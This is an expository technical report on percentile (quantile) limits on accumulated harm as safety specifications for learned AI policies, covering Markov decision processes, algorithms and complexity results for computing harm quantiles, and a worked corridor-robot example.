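# Percentile limits on harm as safety specifications for learned AI policies

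## What the specification says

A percentile limit on harm is a safety requirement for an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully predict. It combines a harm budget, r, which is the most harm the agent may do on the way to its goal, with a level, p, which is the required probability of reaching the goal within that budget. For instance, a delivery robot might have to reach the door with no more than three units of damage in 99 attempts out of 100. The remaining 1 in 100 is the violation allowance, 1 − p, which covers attempts in which the robot does too much damage or never arrives.

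For a given p, the smallest r that makes the requirement true is called a quantile. Researchers in probabilistic model checking, the branch of computer science that computes how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, can calculate this quantile exactly when they have a complete mathematical model of the system. Learned agents are harder to analyse because their behaviour comes from training, usually in the form of a neural network, and often nobody has a complete model of the world in which they act. It is still unknown whether the quantile can serve as a risk budget for these agents, meaning a figure that a developer commits to and an outsider can check.

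### Runs, policies and accumulated harm

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state after each action. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes an MDP as a series of rounds in which a controller picks an action and the next state is then determined by chance. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

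An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A simple policy always takes the same action in the same state. Others choose at random or take account of what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. The same is true whether the policy is a handwritten rule or a trained neural network with frozen weights, although the network's chain may be far too large to write down.

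A run is one passage through the model. To measure harm, the modeller assigns each step a cost of zero or more, and the accumulated harm is the sum of these costs along a run. Since no cost is negative, the sum never falls, so an agent that has exceeded a limit on harm cannot get back under it later in the run. Verification papers call this sum accumulated reward, even when it measures something undesirable, such as waiting time, while learning papers call it cumulative cost.

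Randour and colleagues add up the costs until the run first reaches a target state, and set the total to infinity if it never does. The requirement therefore doesn't cover harm done after that point, so a designer who also worries about the robot's trip home has to place the target at the end of that trip.

Write H for this total. The requirement is then

Pr(H ≤ r) ≥ p,

and the harm quantile at level p is

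Q(p) = inf { r ≥ 0 : Pr(H ≤ r) ≥ p }.

"Inf" stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set. In a finite model, if the infimum is finite, it is itself a budget that meets the requirement. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, prove this from the fact that only finitely many different totals lie below any given number. The requirement therefore holds at a budget r exactly when r is at least Q(p).

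The quantile is infinite if the agent reaches the goal with a probability below p. Raising the budget r makes runs that reach the goal with more harm count towards the requirement, but runs that miss the goal never count. No r then satisfies the requirement, so the set in the formula is empty, and the infimum of the empty set is infinity by convention. An infinite harm quantile therefore need not mean a great deal of harm, since a robot that misses its goal because it is stuck in a ditch may have done almost none.

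When the policy is not yet fixed, the quantile has two versions. The best-case quantile is the smallest budget the agent can meet by choosing the best actions, while the worst-case quantile is the smallest budget that holds for every choice of actions. The worst case matters when someone or something other than the agent chooses the actions, such as a scheduler that decides which of several programs runs next. For a single fixed policy, the two versions are equal.

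### A corridor with two ways through

A robot has to get from one end of a corridor to the other. It can go carefully, which adds 2 units of harm and always works, or quickly, which adds 1 unit and works with probability 0.8. If the quick attempt fails, the unit of harm still counts, and the robot is still in the corridor and has to choose again.

Take the policy "always quick". Each attempt costs 1, so a budget of r pays for r attempts, and the robot misses the requirement only if all of them fail. The chance of that is 0.2 multiplied by itself r times. For whole numbers r,

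Pr(H ≤ r) = 1 − 0.2^r.

| Harm budget r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arriving in budget, always quick | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 | 0.9984 |
| Probability of arriving in budget, always careful | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 0.99, the quick policy's harm quantile is 3, because a budget of 2 is too small and a budget of 3 is enough. The careful policy's quantile is 2, so it is better by this measure. At p = 0.8, the quick policy is better, with a quantile of 1 compared with 2 for the careful policy. At p = 1, the quick policy has no finite quantile, because no fixed number of attempts guarantees that the robot arrives, even though it eventually arrives with probability 1.

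The quantile is also infinite when the robot's probability of reaching the far end is below p. Suppose we change the corridor so that a quick attempt still succeeds with probability 0.8, but leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.18 and drops it into an inescapable hole with probability 0.02. The robot now reaches the far end with probability 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976, so the quantile is infinite at p = 0.99 but still 3 at p = 0.95.

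The corridor also gives a reason for the agent to track how much of its harm budget it has used. Going carefully is certain to work with two units left but certain to fail with one, when only a quick attempt has any chance of arriving within budget. The robot is in the same place in both cases, so a policy based only on position cannot treat them differently. A budget-augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with the remaining harm budget, solves this problem.

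### Neighbouring requirements

Most work on safe reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and numerical reward) limits the average harm rather than a percentile of it. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list a cap on expected accumulated cost among the most popular formulations. They attribute its popularity to convenience, since expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward and the same tools can handle both.

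The two kinds of limit can rank policies in opposite order. In the corridor, the quick policy has an expected harm of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the careful policy has an expected harm of 2. A cap of 1.5 on expected harm therefore allows only the quick policy, while a percentile limit with r = 2 and p = 0.99 allows only the careful one. Randour and colleagues give a similar example with commuting times. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 in heavy traffic, which occurs one time in ten. The train takes at most 40 minutes in 99% of runs. If the boss requires the commuter to arrive within 40 minutes with probability 0.95, the car fails even though its average is lower than the train's. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes two roads to a goal. The road with the lower mean cost has the longer tail, and its total cost more often reaches a level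 that would count as a catastrophe.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far single runs can stray from a capped average. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. If the 5-unit limit applies to expected damage instead, the best policy chooses each move at random, going left with probability 5/6. The damage then varies widely and exceeds 5 units in about a third of episodes.

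A strict enough limit on an average also limits a probability, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability that an agent ever enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of times it does so. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise observe that a suitable choice of cost makes an expected-cost constraint imply a probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. The implied bound can be loose. Somebody who knew only that the quick policy has a mean harm of 1.25 could apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches a hundred times its mean with probability at most 0.01. That certifies a budget of 124 at p = 0.99, whereas the smallest budget the policy actually meets at that level is 3.

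The chance constraint is closer to the percentile limit. It keeps accumulated harm under a limit with a stated probability and does not include the goal. Jung and colleagues require that the total cost exceed a threshold with probability at most ε, and they point out that this is the same as capping the (1 − ε)-quantile of the cost. Many versions in robotics are simpler and only bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

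If a specification limits harm but sets no goal, a policy can satisfy it perfectly by doing nothing. If the corridor robot had a third action, waiting, that carried no penalty, it could wait forever and do no harm. It would then satisfy every chance constraint on harm, and its harm quantile would be infinite at any level above zero. Engineers sometimes want inaction to count as safe. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for a heavy truck that treats a stopped vehicle as safe by definition and falls back on an emergency stop. In training, the reward normally gives the agent a reason to move toward its goal, so a certificate for the constraint alone doesn't show whether the agent ever gets there.

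The harm quantile counts harm at full weight whenever it happens, whereas learning algorithms commonly discount later harm. They multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1, to keep infinite sums finite. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 500 counts for less than one hundredth of the same injury at the start. If no single step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so every policy meets a limit of 100, including one that does a full unit of harm at every step forever. Discounting also means that a cap on the expected count of unsafe states no longer guarantees an equally low probability of entering one. An agent that is certain to enter a single unsafe state, at step 500, has an expected discounted count of about 0.007 and meets a cap of 0.01. Both the quantile of Jung and colleagues and the main expected-cost formulation in the survey by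 Wachi and colleagues include a discount factor.

### Two meanings of "risk budget"

Some authors mean by a risk budget an amount of harm, and others mean a probability.

Two papers use "budget" in the sense of r, for an amount. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers software agents built on language models, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as e-mail or databases. Each step receives a safety cost. The system subtracts the costs so far from a shared budget and checks each proposed step against what remains. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a similar account for whole fleets of agents. Each action that nobody can fully undo incurs a charge for the loss that could remain afterward. In a controlled study, checking actions only one at a time let a fleet run up as much as 48 times its owner's risk limit.

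Huang and colleagues use "risk budget" to mean an allowed probability of collision. Their planner subtracts each manoeuvre's collision risk from this budget, which is valid because the probability of at least one collision is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with agents that run computer networks, likewise uses the term for a probability, ε, the highest acceptable probability that the agent makes a forbidden change. In this report, "risk budget" means 1 − p.

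The corridor robot's budget is 3 if "budget" means the limit on harm, and 0.01 if it means the allowed probability of exceeding that limit. The two are easier to confuse because both can shrink as the agent acts, but they are measured differently. An observer with an agreed scoring rule can add up the harm in a single run, but nobody can observe a probability that way, so the truck's planner has to take its collision risks from a model of how other drivers behave. Below, "harm budget" always means r, and "violation allowance" means 1 − p.

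### Three probabilities that are easy to mix up

In the corridor example, 0.8 is a transition probability in the model and describes the outcome of one quick attempt. The level p = 0.99 is part of the requirement and is the minimum probability that a whole run stays within the harm budget. An inspector without a model might watch the robot make many runs and report with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. That 95% describes the inspector's method, which would wrongly pass a robot that falls short at most 5% of the time. More test runs can raise the confidence without any change to the robot, whereas raising p calls for a better robot or a larger harm budget.

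All three appear in the work of Mestres and colleagues. Their learner does not know the transition probabilities. The constraint allows the robot to leave the safe region in a share δ of episodes. The training guarantee limits how far the policy can overstep the constraint from one update to the next, but it holds only with a certain probability because the algorithm works from sampled runs.

A percentile can also range over possible models instead of runs. People usually estimate the parameters of an MDP from data, so a policy may perform quite differently from what its designer expected. Delage and Mannor (2010) therefore define percentile criteria over the parameter values that could be true. A policy that does well under 99% of the plausible models is different from one that does well in 99% of its runs under a single model.

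### Where the idea came from

Requirements that may fail with a stated probability go back to operations research. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were among the first to use them, in a 1958 paper on heating oil. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) described the method as one that permits violations "up to specified probability limits", and looked for conditions under which a planner can replace such a problem with one that has no random elements. Filar, Krass and Ross brought percentile criteria to MDPs in 1995, when they sought a policy whose long-run average reward reaches a target value with a given probability.

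The version with a goal and an accumulated total came into model checking from people who build operating systems. Model-checking researchers usually took the budget as given and computed the probability. Ummels and Baier learned from their department's operating-systems group that engineers would rather fix the probability and compute the budget. One such budget is the shortest time within which a program gets its turn at a shared resource in more than 90% of cases. Another is the least energy a system must start with to have a better than 98% chance of finishing all its tasks, even in the worst case. The same mathematics applies when the costs represent harm.

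### What "verifiable" would require

The first difficulty is that the harm quantile depends on the scores the modeller assigned to the steps, so a correct calculation on bad scores gives a useless answer. For a commuter the score is minutes, but for a software agent somebody has to invent it. Pan and colleagues combine hand-written rules, which look for things such as personal data in a tool's input, with a language model's assessment. If the scorer rates deleting a backup at zero, an agent can delete every backup and stay within budget. In Mohammadi's study, every run in which the system scored the actions correctly stayed within budget, but how to set the scores remains the central open problem.

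The probabilities must also be correct, whether they come from a model or from sampled runs. If a quick attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the robot arrives within a budget of 3 in 97.3% of runs, and its quantile at p = 0.99 is 4. Randour and colleagues consider an unannounced rail strike, when the plan that reached work on time in 99% of runs leaves the commuter on the platform. Sampling runs removes the need for an explicit model, but the resulting probabilities are reliable only if the test conditions match those of use. Huang and colleagues assume in their safety proof that someone else has already validated the predictions of other drivers' behavior.

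Finally, the check must be sound, meaning that it never passes a policy that breaks the requirement, or does so no more often than its stated confidence level allows. An exact calculation, a proof about a neural network and a statistical test can each be sound, but only under their own conditions, which a working system may not meet. Mestres and colleagues ran their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that the implementation did not satisfy some of their theorems' assumptions.

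## Computing the budget when the environment is known

When every transition probability is known, the basic method for finding the harm quantile comes from Ummels and Baier. It computes the probability that the agent reaches the goal within a given harm budget, and raises the budget one unit at a time until that probability reaches p.

### States and remaining budgets

Let V(s, i) be the highest probability, over all policies, with which an agent in state s reaches the goal while doing at most i more units of harm. Costs are whole numbers here. If they are fractions, the modeller can first multiply them all by a common denominator. At the goal, V(s, i) is 1. Anywhere else, an action a leaves i − cost(s, a) units of budget, and the next state is t with probability P(t | s, a). This gives the recursion

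V(s, i) = max_a Σ_t P(t | s, a) · V(t, i − cost(s, a)),

in which an action that costs more than i counts as 0. The pair (s, i) is the budget-augmented state. A run's total harm depends on its whole history, but the unspent budget is the only part of that history that can still affect success. With the budget in the state, the requirement becomes a matter of reaching certain states with a certain probability, which is a standard problem in model checking.

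If every action costs at least one unit, a computer can calculate the values for budget 0, then budget 1, and so on. But a robot that waits at no cost stays in the same state with the same budget, so the equation for waiting is V(s, i) = V(s, i), which any number satisfies. Ummels and Baier therefore use a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to linear inequalities. It has one variable for each pair (s, i), which must be at least 0, equal 1 at the goal, and be at least as large as the right-hand side of the recursion for every action. The solver minimizes the sum of all variables, which lowers each one to the value of the best action and correctly gives 0 for a robot that can only wait.

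The worst case needs the lowest probability over all policies, so "max" becomes "min", the inequalities reverse, and the solver maximizes the sum. These changes alone would give the waiting robot a value of 1. To prevent that, Ummels and Baier first set the variable to 0 wherever some choice of actions makes success impossible.

### The corridor by hand

In the corridor, going carefully uses 2 units of the budget and always works, while going quickly uses 1 unit and works with probability 0.8. A budget of 1 allows only one quick attempt, so the best-case probability of success is 0.8. With a budget of 2, going quickly and retrying after a failure succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, but going carefully always succeeds, so the best-case probability is 1.

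For the worst case, suppose an opponent picks the actions. With 1 unit left, the opponent goes carefully and exceeds the budget, which gives 0. With 2 units, going carefully would succeed, so the opponent goes quickly and then, if that fails, carefully. That gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 for 3 units and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.992 for 4.

| Harm budget r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
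|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice of actions | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always quick | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 | 0.9984 |
| Worst choice of actions | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 |

At p = 0.99, the best-case quantile is 2, the quantile of "always quick" is 3, and the worst-case quantile is 4. Some policies require a budget of 4 units. For example, a robot that makes two quick attempts and then goes carefully does 4 units of harm in 4% of its runs.

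Suppose training has produced the policy "always quick". Its certified budget is 3, the quantile of the Markov chain formed by this policy and the corridor. The best-case figure of 2 is too low to certify the policy, since the robot succeeds within that budget in only 96% of runs, but it shows that further training could lower the budget by at most one unit. The worst-case figure of 4 is a valid budget for every policy, so an inspector could rely on it without examining this one.

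The worst case also covers policies that nobody would deploy, which limits its appeal for learned agents. If one of those policies has the robot wait forever or drive into a ditch, the worst-case quantile is infinite. For most trained policies, the only informative certificate is therefore the quantile of the Markov chain that the policy itself induces. That chain is hard to obtain when the policy is a neural network.

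### Why the policy needs to know its budget

In the corridor, the best action depends on whether one or two units of budget are left. But a robot that always starts with the same budget could follow a fixed rule and always choose quick if it starts with one unit, or careful if it starts with more. A fixed rule is not enough if chance determines how much budget is left when the agent has to choose.

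*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives a small example. An agent has a budget of 5, and its first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. It then chooses between an action that costs exactly 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the first step cost 1, the fixed-cost action brings the total to 4, which is within budget. If the first step cost 3, that action brings the total to 6, so the agent does better to gamble. An agent that follows this rule stays within budget with probability 3/4. An agent that cannot tell the two cases apart succeeds only half the time, whether it picks one action or chooses between them at random.

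A trained policy whose inputs describe only its surroundings cannot adjust to its remaining budget, and more training will not change that. A policy whose inputs also include its remaining budget behaves differently for each starting budget, so an inspector has to analyse it with the starting budget it will have in use.

### How long the search can take

Before the search starts, the computer finds q, the highest probability of reaching the goal with no limit on harm. If p is greater than q, the best-case quantile is infinite and there is nothing to search for. If p is less than q, some budget will do, and Ummels and Baier prove that the smallest one is at most

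k · n · c · m^n.

Here n is the number of states that a run may pass through before the goal, and c is the largest cost of leaving any of them. When the transition probabilities are written as fractions, m is the largest denominator. The factor k is −ln(q − p) rounded up, with a minimum of 1.

The proof starts from a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, ignoring harm. From any state where success is still possible, this policy has a path to the goal of at most n steps. The path causes at most n · c units of harm, and each step has probability at least 1/m, so the whole path has probability at least 1/m^n. Each time the agent causes another n · c units of harm, it therefore has at least that chance of reaching the goal. After k · m^n such increments, the probability that the agent has neither reached the goal nor lost all chance of reaching it is below (1 − 1/m^n)^(k·m^n),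 which is less than e^(−k) and so no more than q − p.

The bound is very large even for small models. For a model with 20 states, probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, costs of at most 1, a goal the agent can be sure of eventually reaching, and p = 0.99, k is 5 and the bound is 5 × 20 × 1 × 10^20 = 10^22. A computer that tried a billion budgets a second would need about 300,000 years to reach it. The corridor has three states before the goal if each action gets its own state, and its bound is 3,750, although the true quantiles are 2 and 4. Haase and Kiefer prove a similar bound for models in which every policy eventually reaches the goal, which is 466 for the corridor.

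In some models the quantile comes close to the bound, so no general formula could give a much smaller one. For example, suppose an agent must complete 20 steps in a row, where each attempt at a step causes 1 unit of harm and succeeds with probability 0.1, and every failure sends the agent back to the start. Its quantile at p = 0.99 is about 5 × 10^20.

When p equals q, the best-case quantile is either at most n · c or infinite, so the search can stop at n · c. Ummels and Baier leave the problem open for the worst-case quantile when p equals the lowest probability of ever reaching the goal. They give a small model in which this quantile grows without bound as one transition probability approaches 1. The quantile is 69 when that probability is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999.

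### Two easier cases

The calculation is fast at the extreme levels, p = 1 and p = 0. For p = 1, the agent must stay within budget with certainty. For p = 0, the problem is to find the smallest budget with which success is possible at all. Ummels and Baier solve both with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find shortest routes. The algorithm gives the goal the value 0. It then repeatedly takes the smallest unprocessed value r and finds the states from which the agent can move to states with values of at most r, with certainty for p = 1 or with positive probability for p = 0. Each of these states that has no value yet gets r plus its own cost. Since every state receives a value only once, the running time is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

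This algorithm checks only whether a transition can happen, not how likely it is. This makes it fast but limits its use as a safety test. At p = 1, a one-in-a-billion failure counts as much as one that happens in half of all runs, which is why "always quick" has no finite quantile at p = 1.

The other easier case is a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes when the policy is fixed. If every cost is 0 or 1, a run must accumulate r units and then another r to reach 2r, so the probabilities for 2r can be calculated from those for r. Repeated doubling reaches a budget of a million in about 20 rounds. The quantile can also be found by repeatedly halving the range of candidate budgets, which takes about 73 rounds for a range of 10^22. The method does not work for MDPs in general, because the best action can depend on how many units are left, so the two halves of a run may follow different rules.

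When states cost up to c, Ummels and Baier replace each one with a chain of states that cost 1 each. The running time is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in c rather than in the number of digits of c. Measuring damage in cents instead of euros makes the model up to a hundred times larger.

### What the complexity results mean for model size

Haase and Kiefer studied whether a faster algorithm could avoid the exponential running time for MDPs. They measured a model's size by the number of digits needed to write it down. A budget of 1,000,000 takes seven digits, but the recursion has to compute values for a million budgets. Each extra digit makes the calculation ten times as large, so the running time is exponential in the model's size.

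Their results classify how hard it is to decide whether the agent can meet a given budget with a given probability. A binary search over budgets, solving this problem at each step, also finds the quantile. The results use three standard classes of problem. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, PP contains all of NP and probably more, and PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

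| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Markov chain, no state visited twice | PP-complete |
| Markov chain, general | PP-hard, in PSPACE |
| MDP, no state visited twice | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP, general, one limit on harm | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time |
| MDP, general, several conditions on the same total | Complete for exponential time |

To show that the problem is hard for MDPs, Haase and Kiefer construct one in which each unit of cost brings a small chance of finishing immediately. The best policy therefore brings the total cost as close to the budget as it can without exceeding it, though half of the amounts are random. Deciding whether it can hit the budget exactly amounts to solving a problem about sums that is known to be PSPACE-complete.

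*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) improved the result for Markov chains. Two runs that use each transition the same number of times have the same probability and total cost, regardless of order. It is therefore enough to count the runs that have the same transition counts, and a theorem about paths through graphs gives a formula for that number. This places the problem in the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE that most researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE itself. Checking a fixed policy is thus probably easier than finding the best one, although a fast algorithm for every Markov chain remains unlikely.

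These results concern the hardest cases, in which harm is measured very finely. A model with 10,000 states and a budget of 1,000 units has about ten million budget-augmented states. Measuring harm in thousandths of a unit raises that to ten billion, so the choice of unit can matter as much as the number of states. A coarser unit is safe if the modeller rounds every harm value up, because the calculated harm then never falls below the true harm. A budget that passes the check is still valid, though it may be larger than necessary.

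Checking a budget that a developer has already stated is also easier than finding the smallest one. Haase and Kiefer point out that the check doesn't need to track costs above the limit. An inspector who receives a claimed budget of 1,000 therefore needs values only up to 1,000, not up to the bound of 10^22.

### Several limits at once

To use a single harm score, the modeller must decide how many scratched doors are as bad as one injury. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) avoids this by keeping separate totals, each with its own limit and percentile level. A delivery robot might have to keep property damage within 3 units in 99% of runs and noise within 10 units in 90%. The same method can put two limits on one total, such as a low limit that holds in half of all runs and a higher one that holds in 95%.

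The algorithm adds every running total to the state and treats all values above the highest limit as equal. With d totals and a highest limit of v, the enlarged model has at most about |S| · (v + 2)^d states, where |S| is the original number of states. For 1,000 states and limits of 100, one total gives about 100,000 states and three give about a billion. For each limit, the algorithm then marks the states in which the agent has reached the goal with that total within the limit, and it looks for a policy that reaches each marked set with the required probability. Running time also grows exponentially with the number of limits, unless they all refer to the same goal.

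With several limits, the agent may have to choose at random. Suppose there are two limits, each of which must hold in at least half of all runs, and the agent must pick one of two routes, each of which satisfies a different limit and breaks the other. Always taking the same route breaks one limit in every run, but choosing by a fair coin toss meets both requirements. With a single limit, a policy that tracks its budget never needs to randomise.

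The levels apply to each limit separately. Two limits that each hold in 99% of runs may fail in different runs, so as many as 2% of runs could exceed at least one limit. A designer who wants both limits to hold together in 99% of runs has to state that as a single requirement or make the separate levels stricter.

Randour and colleagues also prove that if an agent can offset harm by doing good, and there are four totals to control, no algorithm can solve every case. Their proof builds an MDP that simulates a simple computer, so that a suitable policy exists exactly when the computer never stops, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a computer stops. When harm is discounted over time, an exact algorithm for several totals would settle an old open problem about sums of powers. Randour and colleagues therefore offer an approximate algorithm, which may return "unknown" when a total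 is very close to its limit.

### Tracking the allowance instead of the budget

A different recursion, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, keeps track of the violation allowance. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, restate it for an agent that maximises a quantile of its reward over a fixed number of steps. Treating harm as negative reward turns it into a recursion for the harm budget. Let D(s, ε) be the smallest budget that suffices from state s when a share ε of runs may overspend. After an action, the agent divides its allowance among the possible next states. State t receives a share ε_t, subject to

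Σ_t P(t | s, a) · ε_t ≤ ε.

The required budget is the cost of the action plus the largest D(t, ε_t) among the next states. The agent chooses the action and the division that minimize this sum.

In the corridor with ε = 0.01, a quick attempt reaches the far end with probability 0.8, and no allowance is needed there. The whole allowance can go to the case of failure, which has probability 0.2, so after one failure the robot has an allowance of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. After a second failure it has 0.25, and after a third it has more than 1, so it may break the limit in all remaining runs. Three quick attempts therefore need a budget of 3, as before. The careful action needs a budget of 2 for any allowance below 1, so it is the better choice at the start. With an allowance of 0.25, a single quick attempt is enough and the budget falls to 1.

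This approach works with costs that are not whole numbers, and a large budget does not enlarge the state. But the allowance can be any number between 0 and 1, so a computer has to restrict it to a grid. Hau and colleagues prove that always rounding the allowance down gives a cautious result, meaning that the policy does at least as well as calculated. Rounding up gives a bound on the other side, so the difference between the two shows how much the grid affects the result.

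Dividing up the allowance requires the transition probabilities and a separate optimisation at every step. Instead of dividing it, Hau and colleagues draw a level for the next state uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and take the quantile over the next state and this level together. This works because feeding uniformly random levels into a quantile function reproduces the original distribution. A learner can then improve its estimates from sampled transitions, without knowing their probabilities, by using a version of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action by trial and error. The estimates converge if the learner keeps trying every combination of state, action and level and adjusts its step sizes suitably. The convergence theorem does not give a number of samples after which a calculated budget is safe to use.

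Hau and colleagues tested the version with known probabilities on seven small problems, such as managing stock and replacing a worn machine, with runs of 100 steps and a grid of 4,096 levels. They compared the reward that each method exceeded in 75% of runs. Their method came first in five problems and tied for first in the other two. In a gambling problem it scored 4.78, compared with 3.14 for a policy that maximised the average. The grid made little difference, and in the machine problem, for example, the two bounds were −2.85 and −2.79. A level of 75% is much less demanding than 99%, although their method had the same advantage in the main test problem at levels up to 95%.

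### From quantiles to a series of probabilities

*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) again uses the remaining budget, but with a more efficient search. (Value-at-risk is the finance term for a quantile.) Suppose the current policy has a harm quantile of r, and r′ is the next smaller possible total. The search starts from the fact that another policy has a smaller quantile exactly when its total is at most r′ with probability at least p.

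The search begins with any policy and calculates its quantile. It then finds the policy with the highest probability of staying within the next smaller total, using the state and the remaining budget. If that probability is at least p, the new policy replaces the old one and the process repeats. If not, the current policy is optimal. In the corridor with p = 0.99, the search starts from "always quick", whose quantile is 3. The best probability of staying within 2 units is 1, so the search moves to the careful policy, whose quantile is 2. The best probability of staying within 1 unit is 0.8, so the search stops.

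Xia and Pan prove that the process ends after finitely many rounds when runs have a fixed length, and they report that it is faster than the recursion of Li and colleagues. It also suits safety work because every round produces a complete policy and a correct budget for it, so someone who runs out of computing time still has a valid certificate. The number of possible totals is still a problem because it can grow exponentially with run length if the costs are irregular.

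### Model-checking software

Haase and colleagues write that PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, can efficiently analyse large Markov chains when the property of interest is the probability of reaching a state. A user can put a limit on harm into this form by adding a counter for harm to the model, but this can greatly increase the number of states. One of PRISM's example models, of Herman's protocol for error recovery in a ring of computers, has 2,048 states, and a counter for a budget of 100 would increase this to as many as 209,000.

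*Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the counter and approximates the answer. It checks whether the total cost stays below a limit with a given probability in a Markov chain, including the chain that results from a fixed policy in an MDP. It calculates the averages of the total cost, its square and its cube by solving one system of linear equations for each. It then fits a smooth curve with the same three averages and uses the curve to estimate the probability. The size of the calculation does not depend on the budget, and costs need not be whole numbers.

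Ji and colleagues tested seven models with between 13 and 2,899 states. They compared each curve with a million simulated runs and recorded the largest difference in the probability of staying below any limit. This difference ranged from 0.05 for a 13-state model of a drone's energy use to 0.17 for the largest model, which describes an investor. At p = 0.99, the violation allowance is 0.01, so an error of 0.05 at the chosen limit would be five times the allowance. Nothing guarantees that the error is smaller at that limit than elsewhere. Using more averages and more flexible curves can reduce the error, but Ji and colleagues say that the number of components a curve needs is a matter of experiment.

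One part of their method does give a firm guarantee. Before fitting a curve, they apply an inequality that holds for every distribution with the calculated averages. For the drone, this inequality proves that at least 68% of flights use no more than 15 units of energy. It cannot prove 80%, although the simulations show that the drone meets that level.

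## Is a percentile the right limit on harm?

Even if the model is correct in every detail, a policy that meets a percentile limit can be worse than one that breaks it. The harm quantile is a single point in the distribution of harm, so two policies with the same quantile can do very different amounts of harm.

### Harm beyond the percentile

Suppose two policies, A and B, always reach the goal. A keeps trying until it succeeds. Each try does 1 unit of harm and succeeds with probability 0.9. B does no harm in 97% of runs and 50 units of harm in the other 3%.

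| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| Harm quantile at p = 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| Harm quantile at p = 0.99 | 2 | 50 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of runs | 2.2 | 30 |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of runs | 3.1 | 50 |

At p = 0.95, B has the lower quantile because all its accidents fall within the 5% violation allowance. Its quantile would still be 0 if each accident did 50 million units of harm. At p = 0.99, the accidents exceed the 1% allowance, and A has the lower quantile. Raising p doesn't solve the problem, though, because accidents in 0.5% of runs would still fall within the 1% allowance.

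*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an extreme case. One controller causes harm of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another causes harm of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. Their 70th percentiles are 2 and 1.99, so the second controller ranks as better by this measure. Majumdar and Pavone accept probability limits for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for harms that vary in size. If all violations are equally bad, only their number matters, so limiting their probability is enough.

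Optimisation makes this worse, because an agent that minimises its quantile gains nothing by reducing harm in its worst runs and gains whenever it can shift harm into them from ordinary runs. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, observes that the quantile concerns the best share p of runs, not the worst 1 − p. He constructs a model in which one action has a lower cost both on average and at the 85th percentile, but a higher average cost in the worst 15% of runs.

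A simple repair is to set several percentile limits, such as 2 units in 95% of runs and 10 units in 99%. Policy A meets both and B fails the second. The percentile queries of Randour and colleagues can handle such a list, but harm beyond the highest percentile on the list remains unrestricted. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk (2014)* defends the quantile in finance with a related idea, the median shortfall, which is the median loss in the worst share of cases. At p = 0.95, the median shortfall is 50 for B and 2 for A. But the median of the worst 5% is the quantile at p = 0.975, so it doesn't measure how severe the harm is in the worst 2.5% of cases.

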